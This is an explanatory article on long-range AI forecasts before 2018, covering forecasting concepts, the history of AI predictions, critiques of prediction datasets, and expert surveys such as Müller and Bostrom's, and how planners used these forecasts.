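# Long-range forecasts of AI progress published before 2018 and how planners used them

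## What long-horizon AI forecasts are and what planners want from them

A long-horizon AI forecast is a prediction of what artificial intelligence will be able to do ten or more years after the forecast is made. The ten-year threshold is a convention that is not generally agreed on, as the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* page notes. Governments, research funders and AI laboratories can use such forecasts because many of their decisions take about that long to produce results. Major advances in computer science have taken 15 years or more to move from the laboratory to industrial maturity, according to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates federal science policy.

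By 2016 AI was improving faster than its own experts expected. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, on a test where people get about 5% wrong. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in four games out of five. The McKinsey Global Institute's *How artificial intelligence can deliver real value to companies* reports that investment in AI tripled in three years to between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016, most of it internal research spending at large technology companies. The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015.

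There were few public estimates of where AI would stand in 2030 or 2050. When the National Science and Technology Council looked for projects that had tried to forecast AI, it named an expert panel of 2008–2009, a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, one survey of researchers, and a new Stanford series. The first report in that series, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), had come out only a month earlier. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the US grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had also spent part of the previous year looking for such forecasts. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he gave "lack of detailed public analysis" as one reason for thinking AI progress might be close to impossible to forecast.

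### Forecasts, targets, scenarios and roadmaps

Planners read several kinds of document that mention a future year, but only some are forecasts, meaning statements about what is likely. The National Science and Technology Council made a forecast when it said machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years (by 2036). Events can prove such a forecast wrong, but it is hard to grade because it gives no probability, and "very unlikely" could mean 2% or 15%.

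A target is a date an organisation commits itself to. China's State Council set one in July 2017. Under its plan, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China is to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion RMB. The intermediate targets for the industry are 150 billion RMB in 2020 and 400 billion in 2025. Officials may set a target they privately expect to miss. Publishing a target also moves money and careers towards the goal, so it can help bring about the outcome, whereas a forecaster normally tries only to predict it.

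The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, describes scenarios as coherent, plausible pictures of a future "without ascribed likelihoods". Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) recount in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* that analysts at the RAND Corporation developed scenario planning in the 1960s and that the oil company Shell made it famous from the 1970s. A planning team typically writes between two and eight scenarios and uses them to look for blind spots. The best-known AI example is the recent *AI 2027*, a story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about very fast AI progress. Ord (2026) complains in *Broad Timelines* that many media outlets reported it as a sharp prediction, though its writers meant it as an illustration and Kokotajlo's own 50% date had already moved past 2027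 by the time it appeared. According to the IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, a projection becomes a forecast once somebody brands it "most likely".

A roadmap puts steps in order, with or without dates. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) proposed a simulated "kindergarten" in which a scripted teacher program sets language tasks for a learning program and rewards it for correct answers. The learner would acquire simple skills, combine them into harder ones, and only then move on to human teachers and the internet. Researchers can be right about the order of steps without knowing how long they will take. They may also disagree about the order. Thirteen specialists met in 2009 to draw up a common path to human-level AI, but they tended to favour routes that fitted their own research, and they produced a loose map of milestones instead. Ten years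 later, Gruetzemacher and Paradice knew of only two maps or roadmaps to human-level AI, this one and the kindergarten proposal.

In practice, people mix these words up. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), from the same translation project, DigiChina, described the Chinese plan as an "ambitious roadmap including targets through 2030". This is harmless as description, but a foreign ministry that read the 2030 target as a forecast would be treating a statement of intent as evidence about what was likely to happen.

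### How forecasters state a timeline

A timeline is a person's or group's set of probabilities for when a given capability will arrive. It is usually expressed as three years, each matched to a probability that the capability will exist by then. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts in 2012 and 2013 for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Muehlhauser (2015) reported in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, that the median answers among the most-cited AI scientists were 2024, 2050 and 2070. Read as a single timeline, those dates imply a 10% probability that HLMI arrives by 2024, 40% that it arrives between 2024 and 2050, 40% that it arrives between 2050 and 2070, and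 10% that it arrives later or never.

The 2050 date alone does not show how uncertain the forecaster is. A second forecaster might also name 2050 but have a 10% date of 2045 and a 90% date of 2055. The difference would have mattered to a funder in 2016 who was considering an eight-year programme of safety research. On the first timeline, HLMI had a one-in-ten chance of arriving before the programme ended, compared with almost no chance on the second.

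The loss is worse when a distribution is lopsided, and AI timelines usually are, with a peak in the near future and a long tail after it. Ord, a philosopher who writes on catastrophic risk, uses the example of Kokotajlo's timeline for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The 10% date is 2027, the 50% date is 2030 and the 90% date is after 2050. Ord argues that if a forecaster with these views says "four years", almost everyone will hear "three to five". By US presidential term, the probabilities are 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later terms. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would be unprepared in roughly two cases out of three. Comparing whole distributions also resolves some disagreements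 about timelines, because a person who warns that the world could change within a few years and a person who expects it to take ten or twenty may hold the same probabilities.

A timeline also needs a clear definition of the event it dates. Muehlhauser tried to define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) precisely, as a machine that can do 95% of the occupations in US labour statistics as well as the median worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost of a person. Someone interested in unemployment would want a different test, say 70% of occupations at human cost, and would get a different date. Few forecasts published by then defined their event nearly this precisely.

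### Where the dates come from

Five methods account for most of the forecasts of the period.

- In an expert survey, organisers put the same questions to many researchers once, as Müller and Bostrom did and as Katja Grace and colleagues did for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).
- In a Delphi survey, the organisers repeat the questions over several rounds and show participants the group's earlier answers, so that they can revise their own.
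- Trend extrapolation means extending a measured quantity into the future, most often computing power per dollar, up to the point where it matches some estimate of the human brain.
- Other forecasters list the abilities that current systems lack and guess how long each will take to build.
- In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a running probability.

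Planners had reason to be wary of the results. Karnofsky thought that survey respondents were mostly answering off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts, and doubted that leading researchers would sit through a Delphi process. Muehlhauser found that almost no forecasters explained their reasoning in enough detail for a critic to identify the step they disagreed with. Even when he changed someone's mind about part of the argument, their final date rarely moved, which suggests that the date had not come from the argument. Planners cannot revise a date when a premise fails if they do not know what the premises were.

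### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters who state probabilities can be checked once enough outcomes are known. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance occur. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures the accuracy of such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

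Suppose two people forecast whether an AI capability will arrive within ten years. One gives it a 50% chance and the other 10%, and it does not arrive. The first forecast adds (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 to the sum of squares and the second adds (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. If the capability had arrived, the second forecast would have added more than the first.

| Stated probability | Added if the event happens | Added if it does not |
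|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Someone who always says 50% therefore scores 0.25 whatever happens, and a forecaster with a worse score would have done better to say 50% every time. Calibration alone is not enough. If ten of twenty events occur, a person who says 50% for each is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A person who says 90% for ten of them, nine of which occur, and 10% for the other ten, one of which occurs, is just as well calibrated but scores 0.09, and their forecasts are far more useful for making decisions.

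Long horizons make it hard to judge forecasters. One outcome cannot separate a bad forecaster from an unlucky one, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Weather forecasters collect hundreds of outcomes a year, but someone who made a 20-year AI forecast in 2016 must wait until 2036 for a single result, long after the decisions it might have informed. This is partly why the National Science and Technology Council wanted officials to track milestones, which are specific tasks whose completion might give early warning.

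### Which decisions need a date

Decisions about what to research now often depend on an estimate, sometimes unstated, of when advanced AI will arrive. At the first of the White House's 2016 workshops on AI, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that there was ample time to deal with long-term worries later, so current effort should go to jobs and privacy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, reported the remark. His advice is sound only if both dangerous systems are far off and the research to make them safe is quick.

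How quickly planners spend also depends on when they expect advanced AI to arrive. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. He wrote that without this belief, AI risk would probably still have been an Open Philanthropy focus area, but a lower priority. Slow projects can still be worthwhile when AI might arrive early. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

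Regulators also face a timing problem. Detailed rules written early may fit a technology that nobody uses by the time the rules matter. But if regulators wait for the uncertainty to clear, it may not clear until the event is imminent, and Ord argues that only the bluntest measures remain by then.

Other decisions look the same whatever date is forecast. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, recommended closer links between governments and AI experts because these would help with both near and distant threats. The National Science and Technology Council went much further, saying that the policies government should adopt in the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears of superintelligent machines were justified. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced models, argues in *Enough about AI timelines*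 that a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing.

Both of those larger claims still depend on when advanced AI will arrive. The Council had already concluded that general AI was decades away, and the PauseAI argument starts from the judgement that the risk of catastrophe is "too high and too close". It is easiest to believe that a measure doesn't depend on timelines when it is cheap and easy to undo, such as hiring experts or monitoring progress. Starting a pause or a large research programme ten years too early has real drawbacks, which planners have to weigh against the chance of starting too late.

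### Three explanations for poor planning

The Council's report gives some support to each of three explanations for why planning for AI suffered in the 2010s: long-horizon forecasts were few, they were unreliable, and planners did not use the ones they had. The Council could find only a handful of forecasting projects. It cited a review of past technology forecasts in which those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. It also advised that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", which gave planners little reason to use even a good forecast.

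The three explanations lead to different expectations. If forecasts were too scarce, planners should have readily used those that existed, and plans should have changed as more appeared after 2018. If the forecasts were unreliable, they should compare badly with what has happened since, and the people who ignored them should have lost little. If planners neglected useful forecasts, there should be published forecasts that were roughly right but played no part in relevant decisions. A grantmaker, a ministry and a laboratory may each have had a different problem.

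## Earlier AI predictions and the first attempts to grade them, 1956–2016

In the 2010s, people who published dates for human-level AI knew that the field's founders had done the same and been wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the founders, said in 1957 that a computer would "be the world's chess champion" within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

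In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts of many such predictions and put the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Two beliefs help to explain the hype. Some early researchers thought that good chess play rested on principles common to all intelligent behaviour, so building a program that mastered chess would solve most of the general problem of AI. Many also expected to learn within a few years how people think, and then to program a machine to think the same way.

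The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good published several forecasts, each for a slightly different event. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if anyone built one within a century, would take 20 years, to within a factor of 1.5, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he expected explosive, machine-driven scientific progress to start in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. Each time, his central date was 16 to 24 years ahead.

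### How retelling exaggerated the hype

Some of the best-known quotations from this period are weaker evidence of hype than they look. Simon's 1960 sentence comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. He expected these to include work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. But the passage only partly supports that doubt, because Simon was arguing from comparative advantage. People might keep the jobs where machines had the smallest edge, even if machines could do every job.

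The other often-quoted prediction is probably not genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also wrote that Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could travel about the Moon for months without guidance from Earth, when it could barely get along a straight corridor.

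The optimists did not persuade everyone around them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered wagers about what computers would eventually do. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Some planners were fairly cautious too. A study group on the US Air Force's research needs estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980.

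The best evidence of what ordinary researchers expected is a 1972 survey that the British AI researcher Donald Michie published the following year. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or close to machine intelligence, when they expected computers with intelligence at the adult human level. 27% said within 20 years (by 1992), 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years (after 2022). Michie does not seem to have asked how confident they were, and a survey taken at the end of the boom can't show what the same people would have said in 1960. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question before 2005.

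### Caution after 1973

By the time Michie published, funders had begun to withdraw. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text or had any immediate prospect of doing so, and the government cancelled its translation projects. In 1973 James Lighthill wrote a critical report that led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Historians disagree about how bad the slump was. Nils Nilsson, an early AI scientist, calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". But the historians Muehlhauser read agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had seen how hard human-level AI would be and had begun to guard against rash predictions. John McCarthy, who had reportedly founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, told a reporter in 1977 that it would take "five to 500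 years".

Money and excitement returned in the early 1980s, this time for expert systems, programs that copy the decisions of a specialist in a narrow field. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser concludes, from evidence he calls mixed, that this boom was about useful narrow products and had little to do with HLMI. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where senior figures urged colleagues to stop raising expectations they could not meet.

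A large collection of AI predictions used by later analysts includes only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made one, all by extrapolating trends in computing power. Researchers who remembered the failed forecasts of the 1960s had little to gain from naming a year and could damage their reputations by doing so. Those failures therefore probably contributed to the shortage of forecasts that planners complained of in 2016, which makes it hard to treat scarcity and unreliability as separate explanations for poor planning.

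### Mullins's review of technology forecasts

AI was an extreme case, but officials also wanted to know how accurate technology forecasts were in general. In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, completed a review of past forecasts for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and checked 1,055 against later evidence. The team assessed whether each predicted event had happened and whether it had happened near the predicted time. Because the team excluded vague forecasts, the results describe only the more specific ones.

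In a review of eight forecasting methods, six beat a theoretical random guess, and extrapolation of numerical trends did better than opinion. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. The National Science and Technology Council drew on this review when it compared forecasts beyond ten years to coin flips.

It is unclear what accuracy to expect from chance on these forecasts. On a question such as whether a president will still be in office on a given date, blind guessing is right half the time. But in 1975 someone predicted that a satellite system would relay data at gigabit rates by 2000, and there is no natural way to calculate the odds of guessing that correctly, since a guesser could have picked any speed and any year. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the random-guess baseline in the published version of the research unconvincing for this sort of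 reason. The decline in accuracy over longer time horizons is easier to trust than the comparison with chance.

That published version, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues' *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Expert forecasts had the highest number of predicted events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen. Predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early. If the same were true of AI, planners would have no reason to assume that events would always happen later than predicted.

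Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had found a similar pattern in 100 forecasts that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. Judges rated about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication as correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field.

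Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, draw a distinction that helps explain why computing is one of the easiest technologies to forecast even though AI forecasts failed so publicly. People are fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning progress that comes from a lot of work and money, such as the steady improvement of computer chips, but bad at predicting insight. One of their examples of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, because mathematicians seldom try to say when somebody will solve a problem like that. A forecaster who extends a computing trend to the level of the human brain is predicting grind and needs to show that human-level AI requires no new ideas, a step that Armstrong and Sotala found forecasters often left out.

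### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala mainly wanted to examine AI predictions as a group. They worked for two institutes concerned with the risks of advanced AI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when a machine would match human cognitive performance.

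The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if a forecaster gave it a 50% probability. He did not adjust the dates of people who had predicted only a weaker system or a superintelligent one. These rules made the predictions comparable but discarded what the forecasters had said about their uncertainty.

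Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor before they examined them. Research on expertise suggests that experts judge well when a task repeats, can be broken into parts, and gives them quick feedback. The arrival of human-level AI is a single event, and people who predict it get no early feedback.

The predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Many predictions put it 16 to 25 years after the year they were made, including 21 of 62 by experts (34%) and 13 of 33 by non-experts (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nothing in the data suggested experts added any value.

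They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

### The spreadsheet error

In May 2016 Katja Grace, of the forecasting project AI Impacts, published a correction titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Grace pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts. Eight columns recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, and one of these was labeled "expert authority". That label applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the spreadsheet.

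The column seems to have marked both experts who gave an opinion without further argument and other people who relied on what experts said. An AI researcher who argued from a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, counted as an expert. Five people, including Good and Moravec, appeared in both groups because the spreadsheet held several of their predictions. Given this mixing, it is unsurprising that the two groups looked alike.

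Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' line of work. One group was researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim specifically at human-level systems.

| Group | Share placing AI 10–25 years ahead | Share placing it more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
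| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups appear to differ. The claim that experts and non-experts were indistinguishable no longer has support. The table also doesn't show that experts forecast better, since groups can give different dates and all be wrong.

The other conclusions did not depend on the faulty column. The predictions still disagree widely, so many of the dates must be wrong by decades. The result on the Maes-Garreau law also stands, as does the cluster about twenty years ahead, since 34 of the 95 predictions in the pooled original figures were for 16 to 25 years ahead. In the new table, the cluster appears mostly among AGI researchers and futurists.

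It is less certain that the cluster reflects a bias. People may pick twenty years because it is close enough to make their work seem important and too far away for anyone to check, or they may simply believe it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds weak evidence that people tend to name dates around 20 years away and little evidence that a bias causes this. The resemblance to failed predictions is also less damning than it sounds, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed. A prediction made in 1990 for 2050, for example, could not yet have failed. Failed predictions will therefore tend to be short-range, whatever the forecasters' habits.

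### Who made the collected predictions

All these results depend on whose predictions the researchers happened to find. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from an edited version of the same collection and found that three groups had made 46 of them, about 70%. The earliest AI scientists made five, all before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met in the 1990s, largely on mailing lists about transhumanism and the technological singularity. The remaining 23 came from people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, the mathematician Timothy Gowers and a historian.

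The people who searched for the forecasts belonged to the same community. Contractors working with MIRI built the collection, one of MIRI's founders had been active on the futurists' mailing lists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI created. A team with contacts in mainstream machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. In his own reading, Muehlhauser found several forecasts that were missing from the collection.

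People who publish a date are also unusual. The vast majority of early AI papers contain nothing about how fast the field will move, and Muehlhauser thinks most early researchers may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but less inclined to write about it. The 95 dates are therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers as a whole believed. Surveys partly avoid this problem because they also reach people who would never have volunteered a date.

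### Do past false alarms justify discounting new forecasts?

Muehlhauser found only one period, ending around 1973, when prominent researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades. The boom of the 1980s also ended in disappointment, but over commercial products. He had begun his research because he kept hearing that today's forecasts are probably too optimistic, since AI has gone through repeated bouts of hype. A single wave of failed predictions, led by a handful of people, is little basis for calculating how much to discount today's forecasts.

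The failed predictions are also weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive than they seem. If it arrives at all, every forecast of an earlier date will have been wrong, including those made the year before. The failures do count against the founders' inference that early success on simple problems would quickly lead to success on hard ones. Researchers had learned that lesson by the late 1970s. Someone who had spent a career warning colleagues against overclaiming, and who in 2012 predicted a date in the 2040s, was not obviously repeating Simon's mistake.

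AI Impacts found that older and newer predictions have fairly similar distributions, apart from the very oldest, which is weak evidence that forecasters were not responding much to events. Optimists are also more likely to enter the field and to publish. AI Impacts guesses that, for this reason, volunteered predictions run less than a decade earlier than survey answers, and that groups selected for optimism run around two decades early. It is therefore reasonable to discount a known optimist's forecast, but the size of the discount should depend on the forecaster and be smaller for a broad survey.

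The form of the discount also matters. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answers from the most-cited scientists gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. A planner in 2016 who thought the whole field too optimistic might have added twenty years to each date. That would have moved the 10% date to 2044, leaving less than a 10% chance of HLMI within the next twenty years. But Armstrong and Sotala advised increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline "dramatically". A planner who did that would have kept the middle date near 2050 and moved the outer dates apart, making both an early and a late arrival more likely. By Karnofsky's reasoning, a 10% chance within twenty years was enough to make AI risk a high priority, so the two adjustments could have led a funder to opposite decisions.

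A planner could also have examined the reasons behind a prediction. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, that attacked the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser judges it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, but AI researchers hardly responded to it. Imagining himself as an analyst for a major funder in the 1960s, Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed optimists such as Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to them. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't be sure, because he read Dreyfus knowing how the next fifty years turned out.

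## Expert surveys and brain-hardware estimates, 2009–2015

Three small organisations produced or collected most of the public estimates of human-level AI that a planner could find in 2015: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and AI Impacts, which ran a website about when advanced AI might arrive. By AI Impacts' count, five surveys between 2009 and 2016 collected the dates by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. FHI ran two, Katja Grace of AI Impacts led a third, and a fourth consisted of Alexander Kruel's interviews, most published on MIRI's website LessWrong.

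### Who ran and funded the forecasting groups

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with a small part of the philanthropist James Martin's gift of more than £70 million to Oxford, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg, one of the institute's researchers, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that in its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and took on less relevant work for the income. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement. AI became a main subject only after 2009, when a chapter in a book Bostrom was writing about threats to human survival grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

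The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relied on donors. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Luke Muehlhauser ran it from 2011 to 2015. He then wrote Open Philanthropy's review of AI timelines. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite reservations about its research.

AI Impacts was smaller still. Grace, then a part-time researcher at MIRI, started it with Paul Christiano in 2014, and MIRI used a targeted donation to improve the website (MIRI 2015). In July 2015, Grace announced $8,700 from FHI and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, enough to pay one part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). Open Philanthropy made its first grant to AI Impacts, for $32,000, in December 2016 and later added $100,000 over two years, paid through MIRI.

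The groups also shared data. Stuart Armstrong of FHI analysed the collection of predictions that MIRI had commissioned, and AI Impacts then re-edited it. Muehlhauser did no new literature search for his review and relied heavily on AI Impacts' work. An official who consulted FHI, AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy in 2015 might have thought she had three independent opinions, even though they were based on much of the same evidence.

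### The 2009 survey of AGI researchers

In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students, and most of the others worked for research organisations or technology companies. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

The organisers asked when AI would reach four milestones. One was passing the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass as a person in conversation. The median answers gave a 10% chance of this by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The median 50% dates were 2030 for doing as well as a third-grade schoolchild and 2045 for scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize. Respondents agreed that the fourth milestone, superhuman AI, would not come before the others, but they disagreed about the order of the other three. One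 thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide its superior abilities. Another thought the test would take the same kinds of intelligence plus an ability to fake human quirks.

According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, some respondents also asked what "Turing test" meant, and the organisers encouraged them to think of a one-hour conversation, since a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery. When asked to imagine $100 billion of extra funding, respondents moved their forecasts by only a few years, though a typing error changed the figure to $1 billion on some forms. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) argued in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* that this view was probably sincere, because these researchers themselves would have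 received the money.

Choosing respondents at an AGI conference probably made the dates earlier. Optimists about AI are more likely to work on it, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to specialise in AGI, so surveying AGI specialists selects for optimism as well as knowledge. In published predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

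AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* says it is hard to rule out that AGI researchers give earlier dates because they understand the problem better, so it treats this gap of about two decades as a probable upper limit on the bias.

Goertzel and colleagues' results seem hard to reconcile with a 2006 poll at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, though the researchers thought the two broadly agreed. The poll asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". Simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than passing a conversation test, which explains some of the difference, but the Dartmouth audience also included many prominent AI researchers who did not work on AGI.

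FHI polled attendees at its January 2011 conference on machine intelligence and received replies from 35 of them, about 41%. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined human-level machine intelligence as a system that could take over almost any mental work from people, including work that requires social skills, common sense or scientific creativity. The median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a system were 2028, 2050 and 2150. The 90% date is 75 years later than the AGI-09 group's 90% date for the Turing test, perhaps partly because the definition was more demanding.

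Respondents to the FHI poll also estimated the chance that IBM's computer Watson would beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median estimate was 64.5%. Watson won, so that forecast has a Brier score of about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A single result a month ahead is very weak evidence about anyone's ability to forecast 2050.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

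The best-known survey of the period came from Vincent Müller, who worked with FHI, and Bostrom. They invited about 550 people in four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

- PT-AI: people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily.
- AGI: people who had attended two conferences on general AI in Oxford in December 2012.
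- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100: the 100 most-cited living AI authors, according to a Microsoft database of academic papers.

Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI able to do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They coined the term so that respondents would not associate the questions with any existing camp. They later admitted that they should have explained "most". AI that could do most of the professions on a list might still be unable to do the jobs most people have.

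In the main question, respondents were asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that HLMI would exist. For each probability, they could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never".

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median 10% date | Median 50% date | Median 90% date |
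|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall 50% date of 2040 depends heavily on the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The other three groups had median dates of 2048 or 2050. The 170 replies came from fewer than 170 people, because Müller and Bostrom counted a reply once for each group its writer belonged to. The TOP100 figures were more useful than the total for a planner who wanted the view of mainstream AI researchers.

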